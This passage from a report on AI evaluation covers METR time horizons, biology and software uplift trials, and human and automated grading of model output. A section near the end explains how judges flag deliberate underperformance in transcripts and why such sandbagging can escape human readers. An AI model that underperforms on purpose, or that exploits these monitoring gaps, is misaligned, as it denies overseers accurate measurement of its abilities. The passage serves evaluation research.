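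If agents can divide long projects in the same way, an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because dividing a six-month project cleanly could itself take a couple of months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. That might better capture work that cannot be divided, but METR would then have to pay a whole team for each attempt.

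### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested publicly available models on abilities that could help to speed up AI research. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The lengths of the new tasks are estimates. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly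 every 3.6 months.

A working week is well above the 16-hour limit that METR put on its previous suite, so the result depends heavily on the new tasks and on how well METR has estimated their lengths. Experts who have never watched anyone do a week-long task could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If they estimated every task at twice its true length, the time horizon would also be about twice as long as it should be.

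The 3.6-month figure does not show that progress has accelerated. *Time Horizon 1.1* gave a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models released since 2023. The original suite had given 165 days for the same period, and METR thinks the change came largely from a slightly different mix of tasks. Replacing tasks in January therefore shortened the estimated doubling time by about a month, which is more than the difference between the January and November figures.

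The result fits what people at METR expected. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra had raised it to more than 100 hours, but doubted that METR could make tasks long enough to measure a horizon that long.

The models did worse on work that requires judgment. For example, they fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations the models designed useful. Time horizons don't measure this kind of work well, because they have mostly been based on tasks that a program can mark. METR had already found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. An evaluator worried about AI systems carrying out research on their own needs to know how well the systems do both on tasks a program can mark and on work that requires judgment.

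### Does human time measure difficulty?

METR's curve is based on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption with METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which agents solved it, and used the data to work out how difficulty rises with human time.

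For most task lengths, the relationship between length and difficulty was close to METR's assumption. But between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks barely got harder for agents as they got longer. A model whose time horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both changes are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

Their curves predicted success on tasks held back from the fitting better than METR's did. The difference was mainly in models with time horizons of about 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period. Some of the new estimates for these models were outside METR's original confidence intervals. The curves nearly coincided for the strongest models, so the correction changes estimates for older models more than current ones.

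Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. They also calculated a score for each model's ability without converting it into human time. After they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the two sets of figures were almost identical (R² = 0.996). This suggests that an evaluator who only wants to know how fast models are improving could estimate ability from which tasks the models solve, and might not need to pay people for month-long attempts. The drawback is that nobody outside the field would know what the score means, while anyone can understand a measure like a day's work.

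It is less clear what will happen with longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian think the method would be hard to extend beyond its present maximum of about 30 hours, and they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate for longer tasks. Cotra's argument about dividing work gives a reason to expect another flat stretch. If a 160-hour task consists of eight 20-hour tasks in a row, an agent that handles the pieces reliably might soon handle the whole, and its measured time horizon could jump from 20 hours to 160 after a small improvement. In other fields, human time may be a poor guide to difficulty even for short tasks. METR itself found that it was a poor predictor of which video-understanding tasks agents could do.

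Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% time horizons are about ten times too long because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of completing a typical one-hour task, 97% for an easy one and 35% for a hard one. Its average over the three is 71%, so its true 80% time horizon is shorter than an hour. The 50% time horizon doesn't have this problem because the easy and hard tasks cancel out. For example, chances of 88%, 50% and 12% average 50%.

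Nguyen and Fithian's results make a tenfold error seem unlikely for the strongest models. Their curves allow for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, and are still close to a version of METR's curves. But that version uses the same steepness for all models, and METR's published figures do not, so the comparison does not directly test Moss's claim.

### Errors in the human times

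Both reanalyses treat the human times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published on 29 November, carries the uncertainty in those times through to the final results. It accounts for the small number of human attempts at each task, METR's exclusion of failed attempts, and its use of estimates where it has no valid times.

| Change to METR's analysis | Effect |
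|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Time horizons 28% to 47% longer |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people | Time horizons up to 2.3 times longer or shorter |
| Any of the variations tried | Doubling time changes by less than 10% |

The error in the second row comes from the way METR averages human times. In the earlier example, three people succeeded in 1, 2 and 4 hours, and a fourth gave up after 6. METR would record 2 hours, but the fourth person would have needed more than 6 hours to finish, if they could finish at all. Leaving that person out makes the human time too short, which shortens the time horizon of an agent that solves the task. The contractors' lack of background knowledge has the opposite effect, because it makes METR's human times too long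 by the standard of an experienced employee. Nobody has shown which error is larger.

The doubling time is much more stable because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor also multiplies every time horizon by that factor. If all of METR's times were twice as long as they should be, a measured rise from 2 hours to 8 would really be a rise from 1 hour to 4, which is still two doublings.

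The doubling time would change if the error grew with the length of the task. This could happen, ErnestScribbler suggests, if METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, and he or she has asked METR for the data to check. Suppose recorded time horizons rise 64-fold in two years, or one doubling every four months. If the people who did the longest tasks were twice as fast as those who did the short ones, the true rise would be 128-fold, or one doubling every 3.4 months. Most of the long tasks rely on expert estimates, which could bias the trend in either direction if they become less accurate as tasks get longer.

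How much these errors matter depends on the decision. An error of 2.3 times is about 1.2 doublings, so at the recent pace, a forecast of when agents will reach a given time horizon would be off by roughly five months. Moss estimates that the supposed tenfold error at 80% would shift forecasts by no more than about a year. But the same errors can change a company's decision about whether to release a model. If its policy requires stronger safeguards at a time horizon of 40 hours and its model's measured horizon is 20 hours, a systematic error of 2.3 times means the true figure could be anywhere from 9 to 46 hours, before accounting for the ordinary confidence interval.

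## Trials with people: laboratory novices and software developers

METR times people to find out how hard a task is, then tests AI agents on it without human help. But some risks depend on what people can do with an AI system's help. A chatbot that answers every virology question correctly may be of little use to an amateur who misunderstands the answers or lacks the manual skill to act on them. An amateur who checks several models against each other may also achieve more than one would predict from any single model's test score.

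An uplift trial measures such help directly by comparing a group that uses AI with one that doesn't. Researchers assign people to the groups at random, so if the groups are large, talent and effort should be about equal in both, and researchers can attribute a clear difference in results to the AI.

### Why these trials are slow

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, asked 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics to rate, from 0 to 4, how much various obstacles had affected their work with human participants. Lack of time scored 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8. After losing a grant, one researcher had to give up a study that would have cost $300,000. Another said a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000.

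The people who matter most to a risk assessment are often impossible to recruit. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift trials. Researchers who study attackers, for example, have to use students or professionals as stand-ins. One team studied law students because it could not afford practising lawyers.

Ethics approval also takes time, though it scored only 1.0 in the survey. It can be a bigger problem for companies and nonprofits, which often have no review board of their own.

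Someone has to supervise an uplift trial while it runs, because people in the comparison group can open a chatbot on their phones more easily than people in a drug trial can get the drug. Researchers hand out restricted computers, block websites, keep the groups apart, and sometimes offer an amnesty to anyone who admits to cheating. The AI can also change during the study. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed, while still designing an experiment, that a model had started refusing more requests after an unannounced update.

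### How many people a trial needs

The formula used earlier to compare two models also works for two groups of people. With the same 80% power and 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. Suppose 5% of novices succeed without AI and 10% succeed with it. Then

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.05² = 431

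The trial needs about 430 people in each group, or 860 in all. The number depends heavily on how rare success is:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 20% | 72 |
| 25% | 50% | 55 |

The median trial in Paskov and colleagues' sample had 110 participants. Split equally between two groups, 110 people are just enough to detect a rate doubling from 25% to 50%, but far too few to detect one doubling from 5% to 10%.

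*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends limiting the risk of a false alarm to 0.5% for new claims, instead of 5%. Under that limit, the trial in the example would need about 730 people per group.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, ran the largest laboratory trial of this kind. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. One of the organisers wrote in an essay published by METR (2026) that the trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Four people worked on it for more than a year.

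The team recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, and gave everyone four hours of training in using AI. The team then gave 76 of them access to the internet alone and the other 77 access to both the internet and the leading AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. An ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the plans, safety officers watched the work, and the staff who graded the results did not know who had used AI.

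Participants attempted five tasks with low-risk materials. Three of these, the core tasks, represent the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The team decided in advance that the main result would be the share of participants who completed all three.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
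| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |

Only five people without AI and four with it completed the core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). This result is compatible with AI cutting novices' chances of success by about three quarters or more than doubling them.

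The interval is so wide because far fewer people succeeded than the team expected. It had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

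The individual tasks give more information because more people completed them. The clearest difference was in growing cells, which the AI group also finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI raises a novice's chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the main one proved uninformative, so it is weaker evidence than a planned result. It still suggests that mid-2025 models did not make most novices several times more capable.

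A different group of users might have benefited more from the same models. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the AI to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. However, people who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have changed the result much.

### Out of date on publication

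Participants began with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, and several OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it. The trial therefore tested access to a changing set of models.

Hong and colleagues published the paper on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session. By then, Anthropic had replaced Opus 4 with Opus 4.5. Later that year, Anthropic wrote that its Fable 5 model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. In its June system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks, Anthropic judged that the closely related Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That judgement concerns different users from those in the trial, so it does not conflict with the trial's findings. But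 the trial provides little evidence of what a novice could do with either model.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back through the participants' conversations from the earlier trial and found that the AI had frequently given wrong advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. They also found that 2026 models give more accurate advice. Testing new models on the questions the novices had asked costs much less than another eight weeks in a laboratory, but it cannot show whether the novices would have carried out the better advice successfully or what they would have asked next.

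### METR's software developers

METR's trials concern a different risk, that AI could speed up AI research. One sign of this would be experienced programmers working much faster.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each listed real jobs they needed to do, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

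Randomizing tasks instead of people makes a small trial more informative, because every developer works both with and without AI and differences between developers largely cancel out. In one such trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. At $150 an hour, their pay came to about $74,000.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time. Becker and colleagues stressed that the result applied to experts on large, familiar projects and might not hold for later models.

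METR began a second round in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The confidence interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning developers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new ones, so AI may have had no effect on either group. METR called the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

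Some developers refused to take part. Of those who did, between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. AI helps most on tasks like these, and random assignment cannot correct for their absence because developers choose which tasks to submit before the tasks are assigned.

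Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI would cut the time by 10% on six of them and by 60% on the other four, for an average saving of 30%. If the developer submits the first six but only two of the other four, the trial will measure an average saving of 22.5%. If the developer submits none of the four, it will measure 10%. Recruiting more participants would not remove this bias.

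Some developers also abandoned tasks after learning they could not use AI. If those were the longest tasks, dropping them would have lowered the average time without AI and made AI look less useful. Others ran several AI agents at once, so they could not easily say how long any one task had taken.

METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks the cut contributed to the refusals, but that higher expectations of AI were the main cause. If tasks still took about two hours, the cut saved roughly $160,000 over 800 tasks. The first trial may have had a milder version of the same problem. One of its participants describes a selection effect in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*.

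METR thinks its new estimates are probably a lower limit on the real time savings. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to correct for the shortfall. Using assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, it estimates a speedup of about 20%, compared with 6% in the full data. The correction still relies on a guess about how much AI would have helped with tasks that nobody submitted.

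METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, and trials in which it chooses the tasks. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but even more developers might refuse to take part.

### Do cheaper substitutes predict the results?

Evaluators use written questions, expert judgement, small in-house studies or surveys more often than trials like these. The two trials show how well some of these substitutes worked with models of the same period.

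| Substitute | Effect it suggested | Effect in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Novices answering written biology questions | 4.2 times as accurate with AI | Success on a typical laboratory task 1.4 times as likely |
| Forecasts of the Active Site result | Success rises from 12% to 27% | Success falls from 6.6% to 5.2% |
| Forecasts by economists and machine learning experts | Software tasks take 38% to 39% less time | 19% more time |
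| Developers' own estimates afterwards | 20% less time | 19% more time |

The first row comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), in which 57 novices answered written questions and solved computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. The AI group used several of the same models as the Active Site participants and outscored experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. The confidence interval for the effect of AI, from 2.63 to 6.87, does not quite overlap with Hong and colleagues' interval for a typical laboratory task. The two ratios measure different things, but the gap suggests that much of the help AI gives on written and computer-based tasks does not carry over to the laboratory.

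Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, collected the Active Site forecasts from 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The virologists' median forecasts of the novices' success were the least accurate, at 30% without AI and 40% with it. The superforecasters' were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%. Nearly everyone overestimated the novices, but the trial does not clearly refute their forecasts of AI's effect, because the overall medians imply that AI multiplies success by 2.25, which is within the trial's confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

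Small company studies are harder to check because no large trial has tested the same thing. Zhang, Knight and colleagues note that some earlier studies had only 8 to 10 participants. If a company puts ten people in each group, and each person's true chance of success is 5% without AI and 10% with it, there is a 21% chance (0.95¹⁰ × 0.9¹⁰) that nobody in either group succeeds.

Companies can get more information by grading written plans in detail instead of passing or failing them. *Section 2*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's evaluations, summarises a trial in which graders counted critical failures in plans that people had written with AI. Plans written with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Either Opus 4.6 was less helpful than the model it replaced, or the study was too noisy to rank them.

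Surveys are cheap and don't require developers to work without AI, which some refuse to do. In a May 2026 survey (METR, 2026), respondents said that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. But METR's first trial was under way in March 2025, and developers in that trial thought AI made them faster when it actually made them slower. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey.

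Epoch AI examined code that engineers had written with AI and used automated judges to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. Epoch AI considers the result an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would not have built all the same things.

All four substitutes in the table made AI look more useful than the trials did. If this pattern is general, the substitutes' errors are mostly false alarms, so they could be used to screen models first, with trials kept for those that score well. As the METR essay explains, this no longer saves much, because AI now outperforms experts on most of the biology benchmarks and nearly every new model would go on to a trial.

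More realistic questions might restore some of the saving. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw, often ambiguous laboratory data. The benchmark tests the agent alone, so it still does not measure a novice's ability to ask for help and act on it.

### A few large trials or many quick ones

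The METR essay proposes a large trial about every six months, with benchmarks for models released in between. Companies have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for a trial like Active Site's. The proposal therefore works only where a company can tighten safeguards after release and a few months of extra risk would be acceptable, which rules out models whose weights anyone can download.

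The essay argues that cost is a smaller obstacle than finding people who can run such trials. It estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million to build, compared with $1.9 million for the trial. A benchmark costs much less to reuse, but the essay says most stop being informative within months. It also says that adding another AI model to a trial is straightforward. That is true if participants may choose among all the models, as they did at Active Site, but to measure each model's effect separately, researchers would need another group for each one.

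Evaluators can run quick studies on the model they are about to release, and short sessions leave less time for cheating and unannounced updates. But these studies are small. Researchers could compensate by combining the results of many of them, provided they used the same tasks and scoring. People interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested that organisations build a shared library of tasks for this purpose. The combined estimate would still average over models of different ages.

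The essay mentions the possibility of a continuous trial, which would recruit new participants as new models come out. It could reuse results from the group without AI, since those should change more slowly than results from the group with AI. Before the Active Site trial, experts disagreed widely about how many unaided novices would succeed. The trial's figure of 6.6% is a useful starting point even though the models it tested are now old.

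The right size for a regular trial depends on how large an effect would change a decision. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat in which 5% of novices succeeded without AI and 25% with it. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Detecting a rise in novices' success from 5% to 25% takes about 46 people per group, so a trial of Active Site's size, repeated twice a year for about $3.8 million, would be large enough. An evaluator who needed to rule out a rise from 5% to 10% would have to recruit more than five times as many people for each trial.

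## Reading and grading the output: clinicians, reviewers and automated judges

Uplift trials need people as participants. Most other evaluations also need people, to read what the model wrote and judge how good or dangerous it is, because no simple program can tell whether advice about growing a virus is sound or whether an agent that failed was really trying.

### The workload

Agents produce far more text than evaluators can read. In the earlier example, a run with a budget of 50 million tokens lasted about 760 steps and added 1,000 tokens at each step, producing 760,000 tokens of new text, or roughly 570,000 words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need about 38 hours to read it. The AI Security Institute paid less than $60 for each of its runs with that budget, so reading one in full could cost many times as much as running it. Evaluators therefore search for keywords or read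 a sample. Such checks are part of the reason METR needs one to two weeks to measure a model.

Grading much of this material takes a specialist, and specialists often disagree. Clinical experts at a German university hospital compared pairs of discharge summaries, one written by a person and one by an AI model. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) reports their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.93 on which summary a person had written, but only about 0.5 on which was more complete or more useful to a clinician. When experts disagree this much, one expert's grade is a weak measurement, and each additional grader costs more money.

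### Distress

Some of the reading is also upsetting. Red-teamers, who try to make a model produce harmful output, may see violent or abusive material day after day. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares them with content moderators, emergency responders and police investigators. Long exposure in such jobs may lead to lasting psychological symptoms, changes in personal beliefs, physical illness and substance abuse. Red-teamers must also think up the harmful requests themselves, and may have to write for hours as an abuser or a terrorist would.

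Nobody seems to know how many people who do this work become unwell. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* found little empirical research on the question. It cites one study in which red-teamers, moderators and data labelers faced similar psychological challenges, which suggests a shared hazard but does not show how common the harm is. *When Testing AI Tests Us* still called for such research in April 2025.

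These papers suggest protections such as warnings, breaks, mood checks and the right to refuse a topic. *When Testing AI Tests Us* adds more secure employment and "de-roling", a routine for leaving a character behind after a session. Its proposals come from other professions with similar demands, so their effect on red-teamers is uncertain. Such protections reduce the number of transcripts a team can read on a given budget, and the right to refuse a topic can leave few specialists available for the worst material.

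### Grading summaries of patient records

An automated judge could do much of this work for people if its grades were good enough. The comparison is unusually clear in medicine because researchers had doctors and AI models grade the same texts with the same marking scheme, and timed both.

One in five patients admitted to hospital has a record about as long as *Moby Dick*, and some hospitals now use AI models to summarise patient records. A summary that leaves out an allergy or invents a diagnosis could harm the patient, so someone has to check the summaries. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) introduced a marking scheme, the PDSQI-9, because an older scheme for notes written by doctors did not cover problems particular to AI-written ones. Graders give up to five points for each of eight qualities, such as accuracy, thoroughness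 and brevity, and record whether the summary contains stigmatising language.

Seven physicians used the scheme to grade 200 summaries of patients' earlier visits, although not all of them finished. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) then gave several AI models the same notes, summaries and instructions. They used 160 summaries to develop the AI judges and kept 40 to test them. The best judge was OpenAI's o3-mini, with five graded examples in its instructions.

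| | Physicians | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement (intraclass correlation) | 0.867 with each other | 0.818 with the physicians |
| Time to grade one summary once | about 600 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Time to grade 200 summaries once | 33 hours | 73 minutes |

Each grading by o3-mini cost about 5 cents. A physician paid $150 an hour would cost $25.

The two agreement figures look close, but they measure different things. The intraclass correlation that Croxford and colleagues used is

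ICC = V / (V + E/k)

where V is the variance due to real differences between summaries, E is the variance due to unexplained disagreement between graders, and k is the number of graders whose scores are combined. If the physicians' 0.867 refers to the combined scores of all seven, the same formula gives a single physician only 0.48. The judge's 0.818 compares the physicians' median score with the median of seven gradings by the judge. Seven gradings cost 35 cents, which is still very little beside 70 minutes of physicians' time.

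This measure also ignores any constant difference between graders, so a judge that gave every summary one point more than the physicians did would still get a perfect 1. This matters because o3-mini usually gave the same score as the physicians or one point more. Replacing one physician with o3-mini did not significantly change the panel's agreement, but for the same reason, this is a weak test of whether o3-mini is more lenient than the physicians.

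Agreement fell to 0.710 when Croxford and colleagues tried the judge on 31 summaries of patients' diagnoses from a different set of records. On the original task, a panel of AI graders that discussed each summary scored 0.768, lower than o3-mini alone. In one case, o3-mini detected an event out of order and gave 3 points for organisation, matching the physicians' median. The panel's final score was 5 because the grader instructed to be strict and the one instructed to be generous both gave 5.

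Judges may do better when the categories are simple. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* tested one on AI answers to questions from surgical patients, which it had to sort into four categories. It agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time and was neither more lenient nor harsher overall. Its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches, was 0.852:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

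These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 53% of answers, and that the judge disagreed about 85% less often than expected by chance.

### What judges get wrong

Pakull and colleagues examined which decisions would change if an AI judge replaced the experts, in addition to average agreement. They tested six openly available models on German clinical texts in three formats: scoring a text, choosing between two, and detecting errors. For each format, they then selected a judge that had agreed well with the experts.

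The judge changed 57.2% of the experts' scores and 41.7% of their choices between texts. The judges' agreement with the experts on hospital reports was still between 0.62 and 0.87 on the usual scale, which would be considered respectable in many papers. Agreement can be this high despite so many changes because the measure penalises a one-point error on a five-point scale only a sixteenth as much as a four-point error. But for an evaluator who rejects anything below 4, a one-point error can reverse the decision.

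The errors mostly went in one direction. On hospital reports, the judge scored brevity 1.3 points too high on average and thoroughness too low. Pakull and colleagues link this to a bias toward longer text that other researchers have found in automated judges. The judge also overrated accuracy, which is more worrying for patients.

The judges were also biased towards AI-written text. Experts preferred the human-written discharge summary in 84.6% of comparisons and the AI-written one in 7.4%, with the rest tied. The judge preferred the AI-written one in 33.7%. One of the six models had written the AI summaries, but others favoured them more strongly, so a shared bias towards the style of AI writing explains this better than a model recognising its own work. Croxford and colleagues did not find self-preference either, as GPT-4o graded its own summaries more harshly than another model did. Swapping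 the order of the two summaries also reversed between 17% and 34% of choices, depending on the judge.

Missed faults matter most in risk testing. Automated judges looked for errors in letters to cancer patients, and their detection rates for clinically harmful errors, those that experts had marked as major or critical, ranged from 13% to 90%. The best judge missed 10% of these errors (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%) and raised many false alarms. A version of the same model that reasons before it answers raised fewer false alarms but found only 62% of the errors. A model specially trained in medicine had the lowest detection rate.

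Fuller instructions did not reliably help. Detailed rules for each quality made every model's scores less accurate. Worked examples improved several models' scores but lowered one model's error detection by about 15 percentage points. *Artificial Authority*, a review of automated judges in health care, notes that examples also made GPT-4o a worse judge in Croxford and colleagues' study, although o3-mini did best with five examples. An evaluator therefore has to test each combination of judge and instructions on the kind of material it will grade.

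All the judges in these two comparisons are much less capable than the best models of late 2026. Pakull and colleagues also left out commercial models because European privacy law restricts sending patient data to outside companies. Newer judges may make fewer mistakes, but the newer models they have to grade may have faults that are harder to see.

### Reading only what the judge flags

Safety testers often use an automated judge to choose which outputs people read. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, a model graded a random sample of 1,000 transcripts for deliberate underperformance, and researchers read the ones it flagged. This saves a lot of time and catches the judge's false alarms, but it cannot show how many cases the judge missed.

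Suppose a judge flags 30 of 1,000 transcripts, and researchers confirm that the model was underperforming on purpose in 18 of them. These numbers fit a good judge and a bad one equally well:

| | Judge detects 90% of cases | Judge detects 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases in 1,000 transcripts | 20 | 60 |
| Flagged and confirmed | 18 | 18 |
| False alarms | 12 | 12 |
| Missed | 2 | 42 |

The researchers see only the two middle rows, which are identical. To tell the judges apart, they can read a random 100 of the 970 unflagged transcripts. With the good judge, there is an 80% chance that the sample contains no missed cases. With the bad one, the sample would contain about four missed cases on average, and the chance of finding none is about 1%. If the researchers find four, they can estimate that the judge missed about 4% of the 970, or 39 cases, and so detected only 18 of 57 cases.

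At ten minutes each, the 30 flagged transcripts take 5 hours to read and the random sample of 100 others takes 17, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000. If the sample contains no cases, as many as 27 could still remain among the 870 unread transcripts, because a random sample of 100 would miss all 27 about 5% of the time.

Even careful readers may miss deliberate underperformance, because a model that gives a slightly worse answer may leave nothing suspicious in the transcript. A sample in which readers find no problems may therefore still contain some. Evaluators can test the judge by adding transcripts from a model told to underperform and counting how many the judge flags. This check is useful, though the planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones.

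Sorting transcripts with an automated judge also changes what people read. In the example, 60% of the flagged transcripts are real cases, compared with 2% to 6% of the full set. If the judge were looking for sexual abuse instead of underperformance, human readers would have less to read overall, but a much larger share of it would be harmful, so each hour could be more distressing.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

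A small set of human grades can also correct the judge's overall result. One method comes from medicine, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose an automated judge flags 14% of a model's answers as dangerous. People grade a separate set of answers and find that the judge detects 90% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The corrected rate of dangerous answers is (0.14 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 10.6%.

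When failures are rare, this correction is very sensitive to small errors in the judge's estimated false-alarm rate. If the judge flags 5.5% of answers and its false-alarm rate is 5%, the corrected failure rate is 0.6%, but it drops to zero if the false-alarm rate is really 5.5%. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 5% to within half a point takes about 7,300 human grades of safe answers, which is the kind of work the judge was meant to replace.

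Another method, prediction-powered inference, works for scores as well as for yes-or-no decisions. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. It resembles the corrected predictions that evaluators use to shorten benchmarks. The judge grades everything, people grade a random sample, and the estimate is

human average on the sample + w × (judge's average on everything − judge's average on the sample)

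Suppose people give 100 sampled answers an average of 3.7 out of 5. The judge's average is 4.3 for the same answers and 4.2 for the full set of 10,000. The sample therefore seems slightly better than the full set, so with w = 1 the estimate for the full set is 3.7 − 0.1 = 3.6. The judge's leniency cancels out because it affects both of the judge's averages.

In the original version w is always 1, while a later version gives a weaker judge a smaller weight. With the best weight and a very large set of judge-graded answers, the saving depends on the correlation between the judge's scores and people's:

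human grades needed = human grades needed without a judge × (1 − correlation²)

| Correlation between judge and people | Human grades needed to match 400 without a judge |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 364 |
| 0.5 | 300 |
| 0.7 | 204 |
| 0.9 | 76 |

A mediocre automated judge does little to reduce the amount of human grading needed, even though it can grade thousands of answers at almost no cost. A lenient judge can reduce it a lot if its scores rise and fall with human graders' scores.

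The human grades must come from the same kind of material as the judge's. Pakull and colleagues found that their judge overrated usefulness on hospital reports but underrated it on nursing notes, so a correction based on one would have made the scores for the other less accurate. An evaluator who reuses last year's correction on a new model takes the same risk. Both methods also treat the human grades as correct. Random disagreement between graders averages out if there are enough grades, but a mistake that all the graders share stays in the corrected score.

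### Can AI design the tests?

Writing a test also takes skilled labour. Each PaperBench marking scheme, for example, took weeks of work. In the experiment mentioned earlier from METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, models tried to write evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful.

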